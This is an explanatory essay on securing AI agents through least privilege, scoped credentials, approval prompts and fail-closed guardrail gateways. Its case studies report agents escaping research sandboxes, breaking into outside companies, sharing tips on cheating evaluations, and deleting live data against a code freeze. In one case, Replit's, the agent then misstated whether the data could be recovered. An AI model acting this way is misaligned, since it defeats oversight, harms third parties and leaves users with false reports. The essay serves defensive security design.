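P(shared) = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ)ᵏ

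Suppose success takes three discoveries, and each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making each one. The chance that at least one agent makes all three alone is about 0.1%, but if the agents share their discoveries, the group's chance of success is more than 99.9%. These numbers are invented, and real discoveries are not independent, but they illustrate how a test that seems safe for one agent can be unsafe for a thousand that share a store.

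Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents also took over a public wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations. According to TechSpot, this went on for about six weeks, and the outside researchers who discovered it months later reconstructed around 18,000 posts. An operator who wants to keep runs separate therefore has to consider every place that two runs can write to and read from, including on the public internet.

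### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It also initially denied the research containers all outbound network access, cut them off from the package service and later removed the service from that environment. It required every workload in the environment to run inside a small virtual machine. OpenAI has since restored access case by case, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

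In the longer-term design, high-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service for specific workflows. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach. It is also adding controls to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits, which is Anderson's requirement of tamper resistance.

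OpenAI wants several overlapping, independent controls to support each security goal. High-risk workloads will have separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. The controls need to be independent because runs had been separated from each other and from the internet by the same package service, so its weaknesses defeated both protections. Adding enforcement points sacrifices some economy of mechanism.

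OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

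OpenAI also locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### What the production safeguards might have done

The July evaluations ran without most of the protections that OpenAI applies to its products. They had no filters against dangerous cyber activity, no production system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds), and no auto-review, in which a second model examines risky tool calls before they run. The monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations either.

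Afterwards, OpenAI tested what these protections would have changed. It built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the production system prompt and harness could reduce the rate of compromise to less than a hundredth of the baseline. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. The reasoning monitors OpenAI now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

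These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a trial in advance would be. OpenAI ran the tests on its own models after learning what had gone wrong, and used that hindsight to improve its monitoring's detection of these behaviours. It does not report how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen in June.

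A hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring when many agents are running. As a rough illustration, the same reduction would turn 700 attacking agents into seven, and one agent was enough to start the main message board. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the agents influenced one another. Some refused to join, and a few tried to stop transfers of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack quickly once it began, although agents recognised that it was outside their task.

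### Does the case show that containment fails?

One interpretation is that controls outside the model can't contain models that keep getting more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees with an assessment that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain a model with strong cyber skills because it exposes too much software to attack. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who says email and shared documents could carry instructions from one agent to the next, as the package cache did. Email would be much harder for a company to remove than a package service.

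The incident supports this view. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents still found several previously unknown flaws. They also returned quickly after the early July repairs, which suggests that fixing flaws one at a time is not a workable defence against such models.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI had implemented the principles only in part, and much of the record fits this. The first message board required only a credential with too much authority and a place to write, not special skill at breaking into systems. The direct network block held. One of the flaws that agents used against OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July was already public.

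The reply is less convincing about the virtual machine that agents took over on 9 July, because there they defeated a barrier directly instead of finding a way around it. The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute if every escape counts as proof that someone applied the principles incompletely. To test the claim, someone would have to specify a complete design in advance and let capable agents attack it. OpenAI's plan to have its own models continually probe its isolation is a step towards such a test, though outside testers would make the results more persuasive.

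The disagreement is largely about whether a barrier can be small enough to verify and still let agents do useful work. OpenAI needed the package service because agents can do much less without software packages. The July incident can't settle this, because the barrier that failed was a large, general-purpose service and nobody had tried a smaller one.

The case is also a poor guide to how often ordinary deployments will fail, because it combined an unusually persistent research model, tasks that may have had no solution, far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow and disabled safeguards. But it shows that an agent without a direct internet connection can still reach the internet. An operator can check for the same faults by listing every service an agent can reach, then checking whether each one can make outside requests and whether another agent can read what is stored there.

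## How much authority should an agent hold, and who decides?

A gateway that checked every use of OpenAI's shared package credential would have found the credential valid, even though it allowed more than the work needed. Complete mediation requires a check on every request, while least privilege limits the damage a permitted request can do. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because accidents and errors do less harm when the program at fault has little authority. They added that if few programs hold a privilege, there are few to examine after someone misuses it.

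### Borrowed authority

Agents mostly work with authority that companies designed for someone else. An agent on a laptop typically acts as the employee who started it, with that employee's permissions. These cover everything the job might require over several years, so a financial analyst may be able to read every ledger, change any file on the shared drive and email anyone. The company accepts this because the analyst uses only a few of these permissions each day and will probably ask before doing something drastic. An agent can use all of them within minutes, and a sentence in a document it reads may be enough to make it do so.

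Agents on a company's servers often run under a service account, which is an identity for software. Silverlock points out that these accounts often have keys that rarely change and broad scopes (the range of actions a credential permits). If a nightly task takes ten minutes, the agent needs its key for about 0.7% of the day. A permanent key works all day, and any use of it outside the task would be a mistake or theft.

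### Two accidents with valid permissions

Replit sells a service in which an agent builds and runs software from a plain-language description. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was trying it out and posting about it. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which he said held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

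The agent ran a destructive command against instructions and then misstated the chances of recovery. But it could run the command only because it had the authority to delete live data while it was still developing the app. The freeze was an instruction in the conversation, and no software enforced it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, which limits the agent's access however it behaves. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. An agent building an app needs a database to experiment on, but it doesn't need access to the live one.

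In a similar case, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service the previous December after deciding to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon instead blamed user error in configuring access controls, and said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It said the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region, and that it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

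The two explanations are compatible, since the permission made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That is a fair point about the permission, but it doesn't explain why the agent judged deletion to be a sensible repair. A company can correct the permission without answering that question.

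### The finance agent's four tools

Suppose the finance agent's four tools have no further limits. A user names the third-quarter results file and asks the agent to email a two-line summary of it to the company's controller.

| Tool | What the agent holds | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search the shared drive | Search of the whole drive | Nothing, because the user named the file |
| Read files | Every file on the drive | The results file |
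| Send email | Any message to any address | One message to the controller |
| Delete drafts | Every draft | Nothing |

The two tools the task doesn't need are easy to take away, because a gateway can refuse them by name. That alone would stop the agent from deleting drafts when the hidden text in the planning document tells it to, and nobody would have to judge whether the text was an attack.

The agent could still cause a serious leak with the two remaining tools, because it could email any file to anybody. A least-privilege grant therefore has to limit the tools' arguments as well as the tools, so that the agent can use only this file and send one message to this recipient. Such a grant also covers harm that nobody wrote a rule about. The company's one policy concerns unreleased results, so it wouldn't stop the agent from sending the payroll file to an outsider, but a grant for this task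 would, because it doesn't include that file.

Ordinary access control can enforce some of these limits when the boundary is known in advance. In Google's *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity*, a training exercise, a customer service agent may query a dataset of customers, orders and products but not a second dataset that holds an audit log. The access control system blocks any query to the log, regardless of the model's output. The same system could keep the finance agent out of payroll. It couldn't easily restrict the agent to one recipient for one task, because the right recipient changes with each request.

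### Credentials for one agent and one task

A company can give an agent less authority than its user only if it can distinguish between the two. Google Cloud lets administrators grant access to each agent's own identity, and the log can then show whether Alice or Alice's agent opened a file. According to Google Cloud, its policy engine governs only agents deployed with such an identity, and a developer has to redeploy an agent that lacks one. A separate identity still doesn't limit an agent to the authority each task needs. If the finance agent prepares reports on Monday and tidies folders on Friday, its identity needs enough authority for both jobs, and the agent has all of that authority on both days.

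Some gateways keep the credentials so that agents cannot call a provider directly. This also lets the gateway limit how an agent uses them. The agent requests an operation, and the gateway attaches the credential only if its rules permit that operation. The credential still carries all its original permissions, so a mistake in the gateway's rules can let the agent do anything the credential allows.

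Besides having each credential expire with its task, Silverlock would limit what it permits through a task template, which a person approves once for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system calculates a ceiling on the agent's authority:

ceiling = template ∩ user ∩ agent service ∩ resource rules

Each term is a set of permitted actions, and ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set. Suppose the template for summary emails allows the agent to read the results file and email the controller. The user may read results and payroll, the agent service may read the finance drive and send email, and the drive's owner has no objection. The ceiling then allows the agent to read the results file and email the controller. It excludes payroll because the template omits it, even though the user has access. If a user without access to the results started the same task, the ceiling would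 allow only the email.

An intersection can't be larger than any of the sets it combines, so another party's rules can reduce the agent's authority but never increase it. An agent can't gain access that its user lacks, and it doesn't receive all the access its user has. By contrast, current coding tools give a sub-agent its parent's limits without narrowing them to fit the smaller job.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. Its permissions last ten minutes and cover fetching the report, reading the two ledgers, contacting the processor's support desk and posting a summary to one finance channel. Once the agent has fetched the report, it loses access to the processor and the support desk. If it then follows a note planted in a ledger and tries to send the full account history to support, the software that runs its tool calls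 refuses the request. The summary has a fixed format of status and numerical totals, with no field for free text. These limits do not depend on the model detecting the planted note, but they can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that is compromised.

This suits recurring work, because the number of templates grows with the number of kinds of task, not the number of runs. Someone still has to decide what each template contains, and policy owners may grant too many permissions to avoid support requests. Silverlock suggests using the record of past runs to adjust the templates. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system proposes removing it. If the same refusal repeatedly coincides with failed work, the system may propose adding the missing permission. Neither pattern is conclusive, since an unused permission may exist for a rare recovery, and an attacker can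 repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. A person therefore approves each change, which applies only to future tasks.

Templates also assume that each task has one user. An agent in a team channel may work for several people with different permissions. The company can run their tasks separately. It can also restrict the agent to what all of them may see, but then the agent becomes less useful as more people join. Silverlock treats the problem as unsolved.

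### A task that changes with the conversation

Templates work less well when a user makes up the task along the way, because each new request can change which permissions least privilege allows.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a developer who asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, saying that the work is finished. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. It needs no other access to GitLab or to the other sites where the developer is logged in. The developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, which the agent needs to read but not write to.

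The system could clear the agent's memory of the conversation and derive a new policy from the new request. This is secure, but the agent loses context that might have been useful. If the system keeps the context, it has to revise the agent's permissions while untrusted text from the web page is in the conversation.

The finance agent can run into this too. Suppose it has read the planning document with the hidden instructions, and the user then asks it to clear out the old drafts. The agent now has a legitimate need for the delete tool. If the system derives the new permission from the whole conversation, the hidden text may influence which folders the permission covers. Using only the user's words prevents this, but "old drafts" doesn't identify a folder. The system could ask the user which folder they mean, which is safe but interrupts the work.

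The content of a task can legitimately change what authority an agent needs. An agent summarising issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another and decide to read both. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* distinguishes this from a harmful prompt injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Reading a linked issue in the same project changes the task only slightly, while sending the issue to an outside address changes it a lot. A policy could allow small changes in advance, but each allowance gives the agent more authority than the original request needed.

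Google's policy engine compares each proposed call with the user's request, in effect using the request as a temporary policy. In an example from Google Cloud, a user asks only for a calendar summary, which rules out sending email even though the agent has permission to send it. The policy is only as precise as the request, so Jordan's broad instruction about email gave little protection.

### Translating intent into formal rules

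A formal policy would make decisions predictable and let engineers analyse them before anything goes wrong. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, such a policy needs a language with exact meanings and typically covers a known set of actions, such as the requests a phone app can make. It is hard to define such a set for agents, because they combine tools as they go and can visit any web address. The rules also use words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on the situation.

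Several research systems can reliably enforce a formal policy that someone supplies. Others produce the policy from plain language, but they usually have a language model do the translation and do not validate the result. If the model mistranslated a rule, a system that enforced it reliably would repeat the mistake every time.

The paper's test for a correct translation is called mutual entailment. The plain-language rule and the formal policy must agree on every decision in every situation the agent can reach. In the notation of the earlier monitor, let *I*(*s*) be the verdict that the company's written rule implies for state *s*, and Π(*s*) the verdict of the formal policy. The translation is correct if

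Π(*s*) = *I*(*s*) for every reachable state *s*

One example is the rule that unreleased results may go only to example.com addresses before the earnings release. A formal version could check whether the content is unreleased, whether the release time has passed, and whether each address ends in example.com. If the agent sends the figures before the release to an example.com mailing list that includes an outside consultant, the formal policy returns Allow. The finance director who wrote the rule would probably say that the policy should have blocked the email, but another manager might read the rule literally and accept the decision.

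Their disagreement shows why nobody can check the test completely. Π is a program, so a computer can calculate its verdict. No program defines *I*, because the rule's wording leaves some cases open to interpretation. An automated judge of whether Π and *I* agree would also have to interpret the wording, so its answer would be only probable.

Sampling can provide some assurance. If reviewers compare the formal policy with their own judgement in 300 randomly chosen cases and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But an attacker doesn't choose cases at random, and a rare disagreement may be one that lets data out.

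*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore proposes weaker goals, all still open research problems. Companies could define the terms a rule relies on, such as which sites count as trusted. They could also restrict both the plain-language and formal rules to forms that software can compare more reliably. Researchers could look for translators that have a known limit on how far the formal policy can depart from the plain-language rules, and that can update the policy as the task develops.

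Google avoids the translation. According to Google Cloud, a language model applies each rule as written, with no version in a special policy language. This removes one source of error but leaves no formal rule for anyone to verify. The wording therefore matters a great deal, and Google Cloud advises against telling an agent not to create servers that are "too expensive" or to keep them for a "reasonable" time. Its better version names two permitted regions, forbids two types of machine and sets a maximum of 72 hours. An ordinary program could check all of those limits, so the rules that work best in plain language often have little need to be written that way.

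Some rules also depend on facts that someone has to keep current. A Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes recommends putting the earnings date in the agent's instructions, so the engine can tell whether the results are still confidential. If the company postpones the announcement and nobody updates the date, the restriction may end too early.

Saltzer and Schroeder foresaw part of the difficulty. Their principle of psychological acceptability is meant to prevent mistakes as well as make protection convenient. They warned that people make errors when they have to translate their idea of what needs protection into a very different specification language. Plain-language rules spare the finance director that translation, but they lack the exact meaning that verification requires. A company could use software to show the director how a formal rule would treat a few realistic emails, including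 one to a mailing list, and ask whether each result is right, so the director wouldn't have to read code.

### Asking a person

When no rule can settle a case in advance, a gateway can hold the call while the agent waits for someone to decide. Waxell, which sells such a gateway, suggests that customers require approval for payments and outgoing messages, and that the gateway deny the call if no one responds within 15 minutes. It also suggests blocking outright any tool with "delete" or "drop" in its name. For the finance agent, an approval request could show the controller's address and the two-line summary, which a reviewer can check in seconds.

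Human approval can act as the second key required by the 1975 principle of separation of privilege, depending on where the approval comes from. In an example from Google Cloud, a rule forbids an agent from starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The engine enforcing the rule blocks the campaign because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that a named vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the call.

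The only evidence of approval in this example is the requester's own statement, so the requester can in effect approve their own request. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to remind honest employees of the procedure. For a payment or the release of confidential results, the gateway should get the approval directly from the manager or from a record that only the manager can create.

Even a genuine second person may stop reading the approval prompts. Silverlock compares prompts for agents with User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that people learned to click through it. This argument from experience is plausible, but Silverlock offers no measurements.

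Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. This rate is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests were probably harmless and deserved approval. It does show that a reviewer gains little from reading the requests. If one request in 200 is harmful, someone who approves them all unread is right 99.5% of the time, and may go months without learning that the habit is dangerous.

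Studies of web browsers provide better evidence on attention. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, but a third of Firefox's. For malware and phishing warnings, the share was below a quarter in both browsers. People therefore heed some warnings, and a warning's design seems to matter a great deal. The comparison with agents is imperfect, because a browser warning interrupts somebody who wanted to visit a page, while an agent's prompt may reach a reviewer who has not followed the task.

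The obvious remedy is to ask less often, which requires firm limits on what the agent can do without asking. Anthropic found in its own use that sandboxing Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%. In Silverlock's design, actions inside the task's ceiling proceed, actions outside it fail, and people approve only new templates and a few high-risk actions within the ceiling. Each approval names a fixed resource, scope and lifetime. A reviewer can't extend the ceiling during the task, so a persuasive request at a busy moment can't get the agent more authority than its template allows. If the work needs more, someone has to authorise a new task.

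## What happens when a check breaks down or no rule applies?

In Silverlock's design, an action outside the task's ceiling fails even if no rule forbids it. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Engineers also use "fail-safe" for a system that fails closed, meaning that it blocks actions when its checker is down. A gateway can deny unlisted actions by default without failing closed, and it can fail closed without denying unlisted actions by default.

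Suppose the finance agent's gateway allows only calls that a rule permits, but forwards everything when its policy engine doesn't respond. Normally it blocks an email with the payroll file attached, but during a ten-minute outage it forwards the same email. Keyword filters often have the reverse combination. They may block all traffic when they break, but while working they let through any text that contains none of the listed words.

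### Why a mistake should end in a refusal

As with the access control list, an omission from a list of permissions leads to a refusal that somebody soon reports, while an omission from a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed. *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints the 1975 passage for computer security students. The passage ends by applying the principle to the mechanism's implementation as well as its outward behaviour, so a bug in the checker should also lead to a refusal.

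Suppose the company connects a payments tool to the finance agent. If the gateway allows only listed tools, calls to the new tool fail until someone adds it to the list, and the first user who needs it will complain that day. If the gateway blocks only listed tools, the payments tool works immediately, and the company may not discover that it has no rules for payments until a payment goes wrong.

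The argument is weaker for permissions that are too broad, because people rarely complain about having too much access. The Claude Code command that needed no approval was on a list of permitted commands. Default denial is practical for tools, files, recipients and network destinations, because a company can list the ones it permits. But nobody can list every sentence an agent may write, so a text guardrail has to look for forbidden content and allow the rest.

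### An open connection that everyone thought was closed

In some of Anthropic's security tests in 2026, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The mistake went unnoticed because everything kept working. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, knew about it.

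Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed before the registry removed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

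The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover the problem until 23 July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. That review found three incidents, and Anthropic identified the fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The open connection was easy to miss because the tests still produced results. Closing a connection that a test needed would probably have made the test fail on its first run. The incidents were also hard to find in the logs. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were already full of attacks the tests called for. Six of the runs in Anthropic's July review involved an incident, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would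 have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Trying to open an outside connection before each test would have been a much better check than reading the logs.

The sentence in the prompt blocked nothing, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but it also found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its incident one at a time, the model judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but during the incident it had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

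Anthropic nevertheless believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A closed connection would have blocked the models whatever they believed. This is Anthropic's account of its own incidents, though it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run security tests in sandboxes that have no internet access by default and can connect only to the model's own interface, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks that prompts give instructions, such as not to access the internet, instead of making claims about the environment that may be false. In its own tests, Anthropic has added a classifier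 that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Default denial allows for this, but an operator has to decide to open a particular connection for a particular test.

### What gateways do when a checker is down

Many gateways send text to a separate guardrail service and wait for the result. If the service doesn't respond, the gateway still has to handle the request.

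LiteLLM, a gateway with an open-source version, blocks traffic by default when a guardrail service fails. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, which lets any guardrail vendor connect a service, has two settings for these failures. One applies only when the service is unreachable, for example because of a timeout or a network error. The other applies to any error, including a reply that LiteLLM can't interpret. An operator can change either setting to let traffic through, but neither setting can override a valid decision to block.

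The settings do not cancel each other out. A request goes ahead if either one permits it:

pass = (unreachable AND outages fail open) OR (any error AND errors fail open)

If an operator sets outages to fail closed but all errors to fail open, outages will also fail open. LiteLLM warns that letting all errors fail open completely bypasses the guardrail whenever it fails.

Several guardrails with their own LiteLLM integrations follow the same pattern. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* and *PromptGuard* describe products that block requests by default when their service is unreachable, with an option to let them pass. LiteLLM documents the same default for XecGuard. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* adds that configuration errors in the Palo Alto Networks product always block requests, even if the operator has chosen to let traffic through during outages.

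Vigil Guard's setting for an unreachable service also covers invalid replies, but the setting with the same name in the generic interface does not. An operator who copies a configuration from one to the other may therefore get a different policy.

Failing closed helps only if the guardrail runs. Vigil Guard and PromptGuard don't run on every request unless the operator turns that on; otherwise, each request has to name the guardrail. If a developer forgets to name it, the application works normally but the guardrail doesn't check the request, so the omission can go unnoticed in the way Saltzer and Schroeder described. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, a guardrail that is on by default runs even when a request supplies an empty list of guardrails.

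Another gateway, Routero, documents guardrail engines that let requests through by default when they fail. API7's AISIX used to do the same for guardrails whose configuration file omitted the setting. *Guardrail Behavior* records that the default changed to blocking in version 0.11.0. Upgrading AISIX can also make a guardrail less strict. Older versions ignored the fail-open setting on keyword and personal-data guardrails, so if someone had turned it on, the upgrade activates it and those guardrails stop refusing content that AISIX can't read.

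### A failure that looks like a normal answer

Fiddler provides a guardrail that searches LiteLLM traffic for passwords, keys and personal information. With the recommended settings, LiteLLM blocks the request if it can't reach Fiddler's service. But the detector inside the service can fail, for example by timing out, while the service itself is still reachable.

A third setting, on Fiddler's side, controls what happens when the check does not finish, and by default it lets the request through. Fiddler's service returns an ordinary successful reply, so LiteLLM cannot detect that the check did not finish. The request can therefore reach the model unscanned even when both of LiteLLM's settings are at their strictest. Fiddler says it keeps this default for compatibility with older installations. It recommends the closed setting where security matters and uses it in its sample configuration.

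Engineers often test failure behaviour by disconnecting the guardrail service and checking that requests stop. That test would pass here, because it covers only the network. To test the whole path, they also need to make the detector fail while the service keeps responding.

Fiddler requires LiteLLM 1.91.0 or later, because older versions accept the setting for general errors but silently ignore it. LiteLLM describes blocking on errors as its earlier behaviour, so those versions probably blocked regardless of the setting. If so, an operator who had chosen to fail open would have discovered the problem during an outage. This mainly concerns companies that have not upgraded, since Fiddler verified its instructions on 1.96.2 and LiteLLM's documentation already covers features added in 1.111.0.

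Small configuration errors can also turn checks off. In Fiddler's integration, an operator who adjusts one check has to list all the others too, or the others stop running. In AISIX, a guardrail has to be attached to something, such as a model or a team. If an administrator deletes the last attachment, the guardrail stays in the configuration but checks nothing, and the gateway logs a single warning. LiteLLM has caught one such mistake since version 1.111.0. It returns an error if an administrator tries to assign an unknown guardrail name, such as a misspelled one, to a key or a team.

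### Modes that only observe

A new guardrail may block a lot of harmless work, and its operator can't easily predict how much. Many gateways therefore have a mode in which the guardrail records what it would have done but changes nothing. AISIX calls this monitor mode. LiteLLM's version runs after the call has finished, so it doesn't slow the call down.

For the finance agent, the company might test a new rule about outside recipients for two weeks by logging the emails it would block, without blocking them. If the log contains 400 emails and reviewers find that 390 were routine messages to the company's auditors, someone can add the auditors to the permitted recipients before the company enforces the rule. The log is less useful for finding harmful emails that the rule missed, because it contains only emails that matched the rule.

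During those two weeks, the rule provides no protection, because an observing guardrail lets harmful requests through even when it identifies them correctly. A company that forgets to switch to enforcement may see many detections on its dashboard while blocking none of the requests, so the trial needs an end date and someone responsible for the switch.

A guardrail set to monitor may still block some requests or leave some replies unscanned. In AISIX, a monitoring guardrail lets a request continue when its outside service is unreachable, but it can still refuse a request that AISIX cannot read, depending on the fail-open setting. In LiteLLM's observing mode, if the scan of a request fails or would have blocked the request, LiteLLM by default skips the scan of the reply. An operator who wants to know how the model answered suspicious requests has to change that default.

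Streaming can leave a guardrail able to flag a reply but not block it. Fiddler explains that when LiteLLM streams a reply with default settings, the user receives the full text before the check on it finishes. If the reply fails the check, the user gets an error message after the text. Fiddler recommends turning off streaming where the check has to be reliable.

### What one failure in a thousand costs

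Suppose a gateway handles *N* calls a day and the checker answers a fraction *a* of them. The number of calls without a verdict is

*N* × (1 − *a*)

If a gateway handles 1,000,000 calls a day and its checker answers 99.9% of them, 1,000 calls a day get no answer. The gateway refuses all 1,000 if it fails closed and lets them all through unscreened if it fails open. If each call has to pass three independent checkers of the same reliability, about 3,000 calls a day will lack an answer from at least one of them.

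Refusals affect a larger share of tasks than of calls, because one task can take many calls. If a task needs 50 calls and failures are independent, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The million calls would make up 20,000 tasks, and refusals would interrupt nearly 1,000 of them. In practice, failures tend to cluster. A checker that is down 0.1% of the time might be down for 86 seconds every day or for almost nine hours once a year, and a nine-hour outage could cost a company far more than scattered errors.

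There is a reasonable case for failing open. Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful and the checker catches 95% of the harmful calls it examines. It misses about five a day while working normally. Failing open adds 1,000 unscreened calls a day, which would include one harmful call every ten days on average. To stop that one call, a gateway that fails closed would refuse about 10,000 calls, nearly all of them harmless. These rates are invented, but for low-stakes work the interruptions may well do more harm than the extra unscreened calls.

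Availability is also part of security. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that sophisticated users of most systems knew a way to crash them, denying other people access. If a gateway fails closed, blocking actions when its checker breaks down, anyone who can crash the checker can stop the company's agents.

The calculation assumes that failures are unrelated to a call's content. This is roughly true of a power cut, but some checks fail because of the content, so the unscreened calls may not be a random sample. The calculation also counts all harmful calls equally. The finance agent can send a summary ten minutes late, but nobody can take back unreleased results once an investor has read them. LiteLLM advises failing open only where availability matters more than security, and keeping the strict default where the guardrail is a hard security boundary.

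### Between open and closed

An operator can first try to reduce the number of failed checks. LiteLLM can resend a check that timed out or lost its connection. If failures were independent, one retry would cut the 1,000 unanswered calls to about one. The retry gets the full time limit again, so with a five-second limit the wait can be up to ten seconds. Retrying won't help much in a long outage, and LiteLLM does not retry when the service refuses the connection, because such a service rarely recovers in time. In those cases, it is more useful to spread checks across several accounts or regions, which LiteLLM also supports.

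The operator can also let traffic through after some kinds of failure and block it after others. LiteLLM can let requests pass when a check is down but block them when the check returns an unintelligible response, which may indicate a fault that nobody understands yet. For guardrails that call an outside service, AISIX has separate failure settings for requests and model replies. Blocking a reply wastes the money the company has already spent on generating it.

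For agents, it is often better to decide by type of action what can proceed without the check. When the checker is down, the finance agent could still search the shared drive, while the gateway holds its emails and deletions until the checker recovers. This limits what can leave the company or disappear during an outage, provided that the gateway can identify the tools that can do harm. The gateway would also have to hold calls to any tool that runs arbitrary commands.

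A simple local check can still provide some protection when an outside service fails. AISIX runs its keyword and personal-data guardrails inside the gateway, so they keep working when an outside service is unreachable. A company could let traffic through when the outside service is down (fail open) but keep a strict local rule for its most sensitive terms. The local rule would miss paraphrases, but it would still catch a project codename.

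Anything that passes unchecked should leave a record. LiteLLM logs each bypass at its "critical" level with an identifier for the call, and AISIX stores the reason with the usage record. Staff can then scan the unchecked calls once the checker is working again, starting with those that sent something outside the company. The records have gaps, however, and *Guardrail Behavior* cautions that an empty reason field in AISIX does not prove that the gateway screened every byte.

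## Is the gateway simple enough to trust?

Failing closed protects a company when the gateway stops working, but not when it keeps running and gives wrong answers, or when an attacker controls it. Ordinary use rarely reveals such faults, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a mechanism small enough to read line by line. Economy of mechanism matters most for the gateway because an error there can affect every rule the company has, while an error in the finance agent's search tool affects searches.

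Two faults that LiteLLM reported in early 2026 illustrate that a wrong refusal is much easier to notice than a fault that leaves calls working. In February, a rule that allowed all of Anthropic's models refused a newly released one because the gateway had not refreshed the list of models the rule relied on. The incident lasted about three hours. In March, the company reported that some custom guardrails could make the gateway copy callers' credentials into logs that other staff could read. Calls went through as usual, and the company listed the duration as unknown.

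### What a gateway adds to the trusted computing base

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends minimal, purpose-built enforcement components, which leave less to attack. A commercial gateway usually does much more than enforce rules. For example, companies also use LiteLLM to switch between model providers, manage keys and costs, and spread traffic, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. The table lists what such a gateway typically adds to the trusted computing base.

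| Part | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Provider adapters | Translate messages to and from each provider's format | The gateway checks one version of a message and forwards another |
| Stored keys | Let the gateway call models and tools for everyone | A thief can call those services directly |
| Plugins | Add custom guardrails, routing or logging | A faulty plugin acts with the gateway's own access |
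| Dependencies | Supply ready-made code, for example for databases | A malicious update runs inside the gateway |
| Outside detectors | Evaluate text on another company's servers | A wrong answer lets a harmful call through |
| Management interface | Lets administrators change rules and accounts | An intruder can rewrite the policy |
| Release pipeline | Tests, builds and publishes the gateway | An intruder can replace any of the other parts |

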